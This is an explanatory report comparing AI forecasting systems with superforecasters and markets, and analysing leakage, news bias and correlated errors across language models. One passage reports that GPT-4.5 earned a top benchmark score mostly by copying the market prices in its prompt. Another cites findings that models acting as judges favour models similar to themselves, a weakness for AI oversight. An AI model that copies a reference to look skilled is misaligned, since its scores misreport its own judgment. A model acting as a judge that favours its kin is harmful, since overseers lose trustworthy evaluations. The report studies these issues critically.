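Leakage can also hide the errors a model shares with the crowd. Suppose the press and the markets all expected a bill to pass, and it failed. A model that has picked up the result will forecast failure, even if it would have made the same mistake as everyone else before the vote. Leakage helps most on the questions where the public record was most misleading, so a test on past events can make a model look more independent of the crowd than it is.

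### Copying the market

A model can still copy market forecasts when the questions are live. Bastani and colleagues investigated why GPT-4.5 was still the best model on market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer ones. They found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt. It gave exactly the same number as the market on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the market was half a percentage point.

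Copying market prices is a sensible way to get a good score, since markets are usually accurate, but the score is then almost no evidence of the model's own judgment. The model also copies the market's error on every question. Paleka and colleagues similarly argue that models that rely on human forecasts in evaluations can match the crowd without being able to forecast questions that no crowd has already forecast.

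The better systems use prices more selectively. In January, Cassi's pipeline compared its finished forecast with the market price and let a model review and adjust the forecast if the two were far apart. The version with this step outscored the version without it by nearly 0.01, more than half of the gap to the superforecasters at the time. FRI wrote in July that the system's overall architecture was still similar. If the system still had this step, it was comparing its forecasts with market prices when it made news by outranking the superforecasters on market questions.

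An AI that copied Polymarket's prices on the day before the US Senate elections of November 2026 would have been less accurate than Good Judgment's superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the two sets of forecasts from that day for 16 races. Polymarket gave the Democrat in Iowa a 43% chance, and the superforecasters gave him 52%. The figures for the Democrat were 74% and 85% in Ohio, and 75% and 84% in Michigan. All three won. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat also won the undecided race in Alaska. If she lost, both scores would be worse and the superforecasters' lead would grow.

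A bot that copied Polymarket would also have scored 0.101, and it would have given the same Democrats too low a chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, and Polymarket was closer in Maine and Nebraska. Sixteen races on one night also amount to far fewer than sixteen separate tests, because a national swing moves many of them together. But this also means that a market that misjudges the swing will be wrong in the same direction in many states, and so will everyone who copies it.

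There is some evidence that crowd forecasts are biased on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A model that copies the crowd would look well calibrated overall but share its biases in those areas.

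### Has anyone beaten the price?

If forecasters are given the market price with a question, their own contribution is the accuracy they add to that price. In August 2026, Dominus tested whether they add any, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entrants with enough questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

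The correction is necessary because some of the 527 tests will look significant by chance. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Among the forecasters that seemed to beat the market, Cassi's May 2026 entry had the smallest p-value, at 0.004, and the superforecasters had the next, at 0.017. Either result would be significant if it were the only test, but neither is close to significant after the correction.

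Dominus describes this as a failure to beat the price the entrants "were shown", which understates how hard the test is. ForecastBench measures difficulty by the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. On questions where both are available, the newer price has a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entrant who copied the price in the prompt would therefore tend to score worse than the market by about 0.008, and one who looked up the current price would beat the price in the prompt without any insight. The analysis shows that no entrant demonstrably beat the current price, but some seem to have beaten the older price they were given. On the leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries are above the score that Dominus calculates for copying the older price, and 34 are above the one for the newer price, though Dominus didn't test those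 differences for significance.

The two near misses also deserve different treatment. Dominus argues that it's fair to judge Cassi and the superforecasters by their uncorrected p-values because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the beginning. It doesn't work for Cassi, which FRI singled out because it had come top on market questions, on largely the same data that Dominus then tested. The correction is meant to account for picking a winner and then testing it on the same data. Cassi may still have an edge despite failing the correction, since including many weak entrants makes the threshold harder for a strong one to meet.

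The clearest evidence comes from models that FRI ran both with and without the market price. Dominus reports their scores on the Brier Index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9, so most of what they achieved came from the market, and their own contribution lowered the score slightly. These were simple setups without news searches, and the top entries do much better. Cassi scored 76.6, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

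The superforecasters also had the market price. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Because the superforecasters and the AI systems both draw on the market to some degree, the three sets of forecasts are not independent.

### What Good Judgment disputes

Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, replied to FRI in July with *Not So Fast* (2026), which objects that FRI is comparing constantly improving AI models with human forecasts from 2024. It describes the superforecasters in that round as "working largely alone, with minimal updating", whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. "Largely alone" is a little harsh, since they could read one another's forecasts for about half of the 2024 exercise. But the limited updating matters, and nobody knows how a team would do in 2026, especially one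 that uses AI.

The company also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. Superforecasters had raised similar concerns in an FRI survey in February, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes at length. Several thought the benchmark favored AI because so many questions involve sports, weather and financial data. One noted that with enough AI entries, one would eventually pass the human mark by chance. Dominus's count of 527 makes that concern more plausible, but chance is a less convincing explanation for several strong systems from different companies arriving at about the same time.

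Dominus checked one version of the complaint about questions. AI systems tend to do better relative to the market when the market is unsure, so a lopsided mix of easy and hard questions could distort the comparison. Adjusting for the mix the superforecasters faced changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

Good Judgment's third objection is about copying, and it cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. An AI system did as well as the market but no better, and its explanations mentioned that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", which illustrates how an AI system can match a market by reading it. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters were at 100% for a cut, the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90% before catching up. The cut happened, but going from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the squared gap by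 less than 0.01, so this was only a small win for the superforecasters. The test was also a backtest, though with controls for leakage.

FRI and Good Judgment disagree less than their headlines suggest. FRI says that AI has probably matched superforecasters on FRI's own benchmark, but acknowledges that the baseline is aging. It says the benchmark is still hard enough to be useful. Good Judgment accepts that AI is useful in forecasting, but says that language models haven't equaled superforecasters in its own client work, admittedly a small sample. Its July post also relied on Metaculus's reports that Pros were winning "by a large margin", which the spring and summer results have since superseded.

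### Equal scores, unknown overlap

Suppose two teams forecast ten events, all of which happen. The first team gives 80% to five of them and 40% to the other five, for a Brier score of 0.20. If the second team gives the same forecasts, it also scores 0.20, and so does the average of the two teams' forecasts. If the second team instead gives 40% to the first five and 80% to the rest, it still scores 0.20, but the average forecast is now 60% on every event and the score improves to 0.16. The teams tie in both cases, so an accuracy table can't show whether they make the same mistakes or different ones. The second team is worth adding to the group only if its mistakes are different.

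In FutureEval's spring results, the width of the interval implies that the head-to-head score typically varied by about 18 points from question to question, so the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome usually differed by roughly a fifth. As with the two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose errors had a correlation of 1, the teams' forecasts could be this close because both were right about the odds or because both were misled.

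Short-term questions on well-covered topics are also poorly suited to revealing a misleading consensus. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved within about five months. On ForecastBench, half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd considers them nearly settled. Good Judgment noted in early 2026 that most of the longer-range questions that call for more judgment were still pending. Alexander reports that in an FRI test about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash) than on ordinary ones. FRI is preparing a new test.

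Human and AI forecasters may share a tendency to underestimate AI progress. According to Alexander, the top forecasters of both kinds have done so every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a general pattern, and even well-calibrated forecasters will sometimes give a 5% chance to something that happens. But if the pattern is real, similar scores for AI and human forecasters would not reveal it, because both would be making the same error.

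Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts on political questions by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, along with the AI systems' reasoning. As the questions resolve, researchers will be able to check whether the experts and the AI systems got the same ones wrong, though the long-range questions will take years to resolve.

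## What systematic errors do news and expert commentary contain?

Researchers have found several systematic errors in news and expert commentary. News reports cover dramatic events far out of proportion to how often they happen, and the experts who get the most media attention tend to be more overconfident. Professional forecasters also sometimes miss the same event together. It is less clear how much these errors affect readers' own judgments, and the most famous finding on that question has not replicated well.

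### What people die of and what they read about

Causes of death make a good test of the news because official statistics show how common each one is. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how often various causes kill Americans. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also thought that accidents killed as many people as diseases, which actually killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide killed as many as stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many.

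Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed this up in 1979 by examining two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, in alternate months over a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reviews both studies. The two newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people, so homicide received roughly 300 times as many articles per death.

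The number of deaths newspapers reported for each cause had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number people estimated. Both could have followed the true figures, so Slovic and colleagues also held the actual death toll constant. The correlations rose to 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. They warned that this doesn't prove that newspapers mislead their readers, since editors may also print what people already consider important.

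News coverage of causes of death is still slanted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares US deaths in 2023 from 15 causes with mentions of those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, it was over 18,000 times.

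The three outlets differ in their politics but covered a very similar mix of stories. Averaging all three would therefore give a reader nearly the same distorted picture as reading one.

However, *Comparing frequency of online news coverage, worldwide mortality, and perceived risk* found that health problems that kill more people worldwide tend to get more coverage online. Both results can be true, because more common causes of death can get more coverage on the whole without getting it in proportion to the number of deaths.

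### Why non-events leave so little text

News coverage favors murders and disasters over common causes of death such as heart disease. Our World in Data gives readers' preference for such stories as one reason. Another is that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same tomorrow as today. Slovic and colleagues quote the writer Richard Bach on a nervous couple taking their first flight, who knew about flying from headlines about crashes and had never read a report of a small plane landing safely.

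News also underreports planned or feared events that don't happen. Reporters can write about a possible takeover when the first rumor appears, when the company hires a bank and when its share price jumps. If the talks lapse, there may be no particular day on which that is news. In an invented example, 20 of 100 rumored takeovers go through. Each completed deal gets ten articles, and half of the 80 failed ones get one article each. Of the 240 articles about how the rumors turned out, 200 (83%) report a completed deal, although only 20% of the deals went through. Whenever an event gets more coverage than a non-event, the record makes such events look more common than they are.

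Warnings can also stay in the news for years without helping much to predict when an event will happen. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock discuss the Arab uprisings of that year. Intelligence analysts had often pointed to forces that could cause unrest in Tunisia and Egypt, but those forces had existed for years, even decades. Anyone who had forecast an uprising each year based on those warnings would have been wrong nearly every time.

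The record has the opposite fault for events that nobody is discussing. Gardner and Tetlock note that The Economist's preview of 2011 contained no hint of the uprisings, the Japanese tsunami or the killing of Osama bin Laden. People find it hard to allow for what a source leaves out. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, students estimated how often different problems stop a car from starting. Some saw a diagram with several major causes missing. They should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but only doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better.

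The news can make discussed events seem too likely and undiscussed ones too unlikely. Forecasting questions are mostly about discussed events, because somebody has to think of an event before writing a question about it. This fits with the high share of Metaculus questions that resolve to No, though question writers' habits also affect that share.

### The experts who get quoted

Much of what forecasters read is commentary rather than reporting. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes the largest early test of it. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. The experts included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Cato Unbound, they did slightly better on average than random guessing and slightly worse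 than simple rules that predicted more of the same.

The table compares the experts' stated probabilities with what happened. The first two rows come from Tetlock's interview with Shrink Rap Radio, and the other two from his newspaper article *The problem with punditry*. "Boomsters" are experts who expected big positive changes over ten years, and "doomsters" expected big negative ones.

| Forecasts | Stated probability | Came true |
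|---|---|---|
| Experts who were 90% confident | 90% | about 70% |
| Experts who were 70% confident | 70% | about 50% |
| Boomsters on rosy scenarios | 65% | 15% |
| Doomsters on bleak scenarios | 70% | 12% |

Boomsters and doomsters both expect too much change, so averaging their forecasts does not cancel that error. Suppose a boomster gives a country a 65% chance of a boom, 10% of a disaster and 25% of neither, and a doomster gives 10%, 70% and 20%. Their average is 37.5% for a boom, 40% for a disaster and 22.5% for neither. If the frequencies in the table applied, the right figure for neither would be 73%. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that forecasters in general gave too much probability to change, and that experts did this more than educated professionals forecasting outside their own field.

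Tetlock also found that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues, as The New Atlantis quotes. Another passage of the book, which Pablo Stafforini reproduces in *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, reports that "balanced" thinkers, who tend to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less in the limelight (r = 0.28). Tetlock thought cause and effect probably ran both ways. Journalists may prefer overconfident experts because they are more quotable, and such experts may also seek out attention.

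These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that a balanced style accounts for about 14% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% of the variation in prominence. The evidence that famous experts are less accurate, as opposed to more overconfident, is weaker. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports a mild negative correlation between fame and accuracy, but fame was one of several background factors that were not statistically significant. The claim in Tetlock's article that the media "often favor bad ideas" is stronger than these figures support.

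The economist Bryan Caplan argues at Econlib that Tetlock made the test too hard for experts and too easy for random guessing by deliberately leaving out what Tetlock called "dumb questions". This objection somewhat weakens the comparison with chance. The difficulty of the questions may also explain part of the experts' overconfidence, since people tend to be more overconfident on harder questions. But it doesn't explain why the experts in demand were more overconfident than the rest.

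### The recession that didn't come

Economists' forecasts for the United States in 2023 are a well-known example of a wrong consensus. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates by more than four percentage points in 2022 to bring down inflation, and increases that large have often led to recessions. In The Wall Street Journal's October 2022 survey, economists put the average probability of a recession within twelve months at 63% and expected the economy to shrink slightly in each of the first two quarters of 2023. In Bloomberg's December survey, the probability of a recession in 2023 was 70%.

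There was no recession. On revised figures, the economy grew at an annual rate of more than 2% in both of those quarters and by about 2.9% over the year. Unemployment stayed below 4%.

This miss is only weak evidence that the economists were miscalibrated. If they were right to say 65%, there was still a 35% chance of no recession. If recessions instead follow such forecasts only 30% of the time, that chance was 70%. The outcome was twice as likely in the second case, so it only doubles the odds that the economists were miscalibrated. Surveying dozens of economists doesn't make the evidence stronger, because they were all forecasting the same event. The outcome did refute the forecast of a Bloomberg Economics model, which in October 2022 put the chance of a recession within a year at 100%.

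Economists usually err in the other direction, by failing to predict recessions that happen. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund reported in 2001 that, a year ahead, private forecasters had predicted only two of the 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s. This isn't a clean test of calibration either, because Loungani looked at forecasts of growth, and an economist who sees a 40% chance of recession may still forecast positive growth. But it shows that the consensus can miss recessions in many countries, and that economists don't generally tend to predict recessions that never come.

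Economists may make similar forecasts because they all look at the same data or because they are afraid to stand out, which is known as herding. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found evidence of herding among stock analysts in 2000. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts, even when they were equally accurate, and they stayed closer to the consensus. Reputation can also push forecasters away from the consensus. Owen Lamont found in 2002 that economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts as they became older and better established.

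Forecasters can also share a bias without copying one another. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko showed in 2015 that professional forecasters' average inflation forecast moves too slowly. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation later turned out, on average, about 1.2 points higher than the new forecast. One explanation is that forecasters take in news at different times, so the average always includes some outdated forecasts. Kim, Lim and Shaw's remedy for analysts' earnings forecasts, adding a multiple of the latest change, would also suit this pattern.

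### One source, many articles

The amount of text on a subject also depends on how often outlets repeat one another. News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell their stories to other outlets, which may print them in full or rewrite them. An outlet without its own source can cite a rival's report, and a third outlet can then cite both outlets.

Tetlock's article on pundits, for example, appeared under two titles. Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers, published it in May 2006 as *How Accurate Are Your Pet Pundits?*, and the Jerusalem Post ran it as *The problem with punditry*. A search engine could return both, and a program that compared only titles would count them as two articles.

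Writers who repeat a finding can also leave out the original author's doubts. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) traces how others have cited the research on causes of death, now a standard example in psychology. Slovic and colleagues had left open whether newspapers influence readers or readers influence newspapers, but Daniel Kahneman wrote in 2011 that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage". Pachur found that the evidence behind such statements comes almost entirely from the 1978 study, so seeing the claim in several textbooks gives a reader little additional evidence for it.

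### Readers who correct for the slant

Pachur then tested the claim using the original American data and two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. He ranked each cause of death from 0 (the rarest) to 1 (the most common), first by actual deaths, then by media coverage and finally by people's estimates. Relative to their ranks by actual deaths, dramatic causes ranked 0.26 higher than undramatic ones in media coverage, but only 0.03 higher in people's estimates, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The famous pattern appeared only in the American data, and the combined evidence from all three countries was about seven to one against it.

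The number of cases people could recall among those they knew predicted their estimates in all three countries. They seem to have given the news little weight and relied on their acquaintances, who were a better sample than the news. A language model has no acquaintances to recall, but it can look up a mortality table.

The German and Swiss studies had only 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur was a co-author of both. Comparing ranks can also miss errors in the size of estimates when their order is right. People may do worse on subjects where they have no sample of their own, such as national crime trends. Our World in Data notes that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime has fallen a lot over that period.

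Forecasting crowds and markets are further evidence that readers can correct for slanted news. Their participants read the same news as everyone else, yet their probabilities are often close to how often events happen. In a three-year geopolitical tournament with thousands of forecasters, overconfidence was only about 3%. Gardner and Tetlock suggest in Cato Unbound that attentive readers of good newspapers forecast political events about as well as specialists do, which would mean the news contains much of the useful information despite its slant.

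They also point out that weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals, because they make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who forecasts hundreds of takeovers or ceasefires can learn in the same way how often the expected outcome fails to happen. This is much harder to learn for rare events. The United States has had four recessions since 1990, too few to learn how much to discount a consensus that another is coming.

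## Do different AI models make the same forecasting errors?

If the slant in news and commentary gets into AI forecasts, models from different companies should tend to be wrong about the same events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models on hundreds of questions, found an average error correlation of 0.77, and called them "a single oracle with noise". The models do seem to share errors, but the correlation is weak evidence of this because Spiro measures every model's error against the same unpredictable outcome. The errors would be correlated even if the models had almost nothing in common.

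### Three models and 568 questions

Spiro tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025. All three are 2024-generation models. They saw each question's title and background, had no web search, and had to answer with only a number.

Many of the questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the answers might have been in the training data. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models came within five points of the correct answer, and removed 154 questions (27%) on this basis.

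| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 unflagged questions | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |
| Average lean towards Yes, in points | 11.8 | 7.1 | 14.0 | – |

The community did far better than any model, though its members could follow the news while a question was open.

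The leak check is crude. If three models sensibly give 2% to an unlikely event and it doesn't happen, the check counts their correct forecasts as a leak. It removes only correct answers, so scores on the remaining questions look worse than they should. It also misses any leak that reached only one or two of the models. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) used a safer rule, keeping only questions that resolved after the newest model's training data ended. It tested 15 models without web search on questions from Manifold. On the full set of questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 36% higher than the large models' average forecast. On the later questions the gap was only 9%, so much of the large models' apparent advantage may have been memory.

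All three of Spiro's models gave Yes too high a probability on average. With 568 questions, chance would typically move these averages by less than two points, so it is unlikely to explain a lean of 7 to 14 points. But caution could produce such a lean even if the models don't expect too much drama. Suppose 30% of questions resolve to Yes and a model's forecasts average 30%. If the model then moves every forecast halfway to 50% out of caution, the average rises to 40%, a ten-point lean towards Yes. Spiro's other two studies test whether the models' leans match those of human forecasters and whether people have picked up these leans from AI.

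The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Leaving out the flagged questions barely changed the average correlation of 0.77. Spiro calculates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the formula for the effective number of forecasters gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2.

### Every error contains the same outcome

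Two forecasters' errors can have a correlation of 1 even when both are perfectly calibrated, and can also be highly correlated when both have almost no information.

Suppose 30% of events happen, and two forecasters each toss their own coin for every question, answering 10% on heads and 50% on tails. Their forecasts average 30% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and neither forecast has any connection to the other or to the outcome. If p₁ and p₂ are the forecasts and o is the outcome (1 or 0), the covariance of the errors is

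cov(p₁ − o, p₂ − o) = cov(p₁, p₂) − cov(p₁, o) − cov(p₂, o) + var(o).

The first three terms are zero because the coin tosses are independent of each other and of the events. That leaves the variance of the outcome, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The variance of each forecaster's error is 0.21 plus 0.04 for the coin tosses, or 0.25. The correlation is therefore 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84, higher than Spiro's 0.77, even though the two forecasters share only the knowledge of how often events happen.

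The effective number of forecasters is just as misleading here. At a correlation of 0.84, ten coin-tossers count as only 1.2 independent forecasters. But averaging the ten lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.214, and averaging an infinite number would lower it only to 0.21, which reflects the uncertainty in the events themselves. Averaging ten therefore removes 90% of the error that averaging can remove.

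Spiro's own figures show that the models often disagreed. The difference between two models' errors on a question equals the difference between their forecasts, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. The reported scores, leans and correlations imply a root-mean-square gap of 25 to 29 points between models' forecasts, which is large if the models act as a single oracle. They also imply that a plain average of the three models' forecasts would have scored about 0.15, better than the best model's 0.161.

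Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and concludes that AI errors are three to five times as correlated. Spiro credits the range to a 2014 paper by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, that paper used a survey in which professional economists forecast economic indicators. Errors in forecasting a quantity such as growth aren't comparable with errors in forecasting a yes-or-no event.

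On yes-or-no questions, such a low correlation would be very surprising for competent forecasters. If two people each have a Brier score of 0.15 and neither forecasts too high or too low on average, a correlation of 0.2 between their errors means that their forecasts typically differ by 49 percentage points. Competent forecasters rarely disagree that much. A fair comparison would calculate the correlations between individual humans' errors on the same 568 questions in the same way.

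### Taking the outcome out

The table shows what several other measures of shared error would give for the coin-tossers. The two coin-tossers share no misjudgments, so a measure of shared misjudgment should be zero for them.

| Measure | Result for the coin-tossers |
|---|---|
| Correlation of errors | 0.84 |
| Correlation of squared errors | 0.50 |
| Correlation of absolute errors (ignoring direction) | 0.46 |
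| Correlation of departures from a better forecaster | 0.69 |
| The same, on questions where the better forecaster gives the same probability | 0 |

The fourth measure replaces the outcome with the probability given by a stronger forecaster, such as a superforecaster team or a market. This removes luck, because a model's error no longer includes what the stronger forecaster also couldn't foresee. The table assumes the stronger forecaster's probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 points. The coin-tossers still get 0.69, because both lack whatever the stronger forecaster knows. Comparing only questions to which the stronger forecaster gives about the same probability removes this effect as well.

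*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) measures a model's error as the gap between its forecast and the market price. The gap depended most on facts the model confidently misremembered, rather than on facts it didn't know. This measure counts a model as wrong whenever the model correctly disagrees with a mistaken market, and it can't detect errors that the models and the market share.

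Spiro doesn't report the models' departures from the community's forecasts, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of how correlated they were. The models' errors have an average variance of about 0.162 and an average covariance of about 0.125. Both include error that even a good crowd couldn't avoid, which can be approximated by the community's Brier score of 0.084. Subtracting that score leaves a covariance of 0.041 and a variance of 0.078, for a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. This estimate assumes that the community was well calibrated and that the models knew nothing the community didn't. The leaked answers make the second assumption only partly true.

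Some of the remaining overlap may come from shared ignorance rather than shared misjudgment, since none of the models could read the news. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to separate the two. It defines bias as a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low, information as the variation in forecasts that correlates with the outcome, and noise as the variation that doesn't.

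In their example, a fair coin is flipped twice, and people forecast the chance that both flips will be heads. The right forecast is 25% before either result is known. Someone who hears the first result should change the forecast to 0% or 50%, and that change is information. Someone who hears nothing but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time forecasts 36%, and that error is bias. Someone who mistakes the result of an unrelated coin for the first flip also changes the forecast to 0% or 50%, but that change is noise.

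A whole group can share each of these. If nobody hears anything about the flips, everyone gives two heads a 25% chance. They are all far off when two heads come up, but nobody has made a mistake. If everyone mistakes the same unrelated coin for the first flip, they share the same noise, and averaging their forecasts won't remove it. Shared bias and shared noise are the errors to worry about when many models agree.

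Douven's data appear to contain a large amount of both. Of the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, 44 resolved to Yes, so someone who answered 47% every time would have scored 0.249. The plain average of the 15 models did worse, scoring 0.313, and on the whole it gave no higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. The extra 0.064 must therefore come mostly from forecasts that leaned in one direction, or moved in ways unrelated to the outcomes, by about 25 points on a typical question.

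If each model's 25 points of noise had been independent, averaging 15 models would have reduced it to about 6 points. The models' forecasts must have risen and fallen together, or been biased in the same direction, for reasons unrelated to the outcomes. This is better evidence of shared error than Spiro's correlation, because chance in the outcomes could less easily produce it. The models included some as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But 94 questions is a small sample, and none of the models could search for news.

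### The same wrong answers on quizzes

Quizzes avoid the problem of luck because the right answer already exists. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models, mostly using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

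When two models both answered a question wrong on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time. Most of those questions had ten options, so chance agreement was only 13%. Adjusting for chance brings the two results closer together. Agreement beyond chance was 40% of the maximum possible on Helm, calculated as (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), and 34% on Hugging Face.

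Kim and colleagues found that models' errors overlapped more if the models came from the same company or had the same underlying design. They also found more overlap among more accurate models, even after allowing for those similarities. So picking the best model from each of several companies may provide less variety than expected.

Part of the overlap in errors among accurate models has a less worrying explanation. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so trick questions and questions with a mistake in the answer key make up a larger share of its errors. If two models are each marked right on 90% of questions, and the key is wrong on 3%, then 30% of each model's "errors" could be correct answers that both models gave.

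Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a human's. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But each error was a model's rating minus the same human rating, so any quirk in the human's judgment appears in every model's error. The outcome has the same role in Spiro's study as the human rating does here.

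*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more refined measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It adjusts for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Two independent models that each get 90% of four-option questions right will agree at least 81% of the time, while two that get 50% right will agree only about 33%. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options rather than just its top choice. Goel and colleagues likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also found that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

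The final stages of training may be one reason for the similarity. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested models on TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies therefore gave about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about as much as 2.2.

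Begin and colleagues then compared versions of a model before and after preference optimization, a training step that steers a model towards answers that raters prefer. For one model, Tulu 3, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison between companies, since only that step differed. It also makes it more plausible that models hedge because they were tuned on people's ratings, as Alur and colleagues suspect. But the evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title, because the agents were trading on quiz answers in a simulated market, and models trained on the same text are most likely to make the same mistakes on a quiz about popular misconceptions.

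Fermi estimation, the rough calculation of an unknown quantity, is closer to forecasting than a quiz is. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that estimates from different small models had an error correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family didn't make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families. The paper doesn't attribute all of the correlation to shared training text, since badly constructed questions or a faulty answer key would have the same effect.

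These studies suggest that models share many factual errors, but forecasting errors are harder to identify than wrong quiz answers, because a 20% forecast may have been exactly right even if the event happened. Quizzes also mainly test what a model learned in training, whereas a forecasting system first reads the latest news. That news could correct an error learned in training or give every system the same misleading report.

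### Systems that read the news

The best current forecasting systems all search for information, so the older results may not apply to them. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 150 Kalshi markets, at five points in each market's life. The models didn't see the market prices.

Spiro's measure can be calculated from the published scores for one pair of models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, which was the best-performing pair. Claude's Brier score was 6.8% higher than the market's and Kimi's was 21.4% higher, while the average of their forecasts scored 4.1% higher. Averaging two forecasts gives a Brier score below the mean of their separate scores by a quarter of the mean squared difference between the forecasts. The three scores therefore determine that difference, and from it the correlation between the two models' errors, which is about 0.83. On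 this measure, web search hasn't made newer models' errors look independent, though scoring both models against the same outcomes inflates the correlation as much as it did for Spiro.

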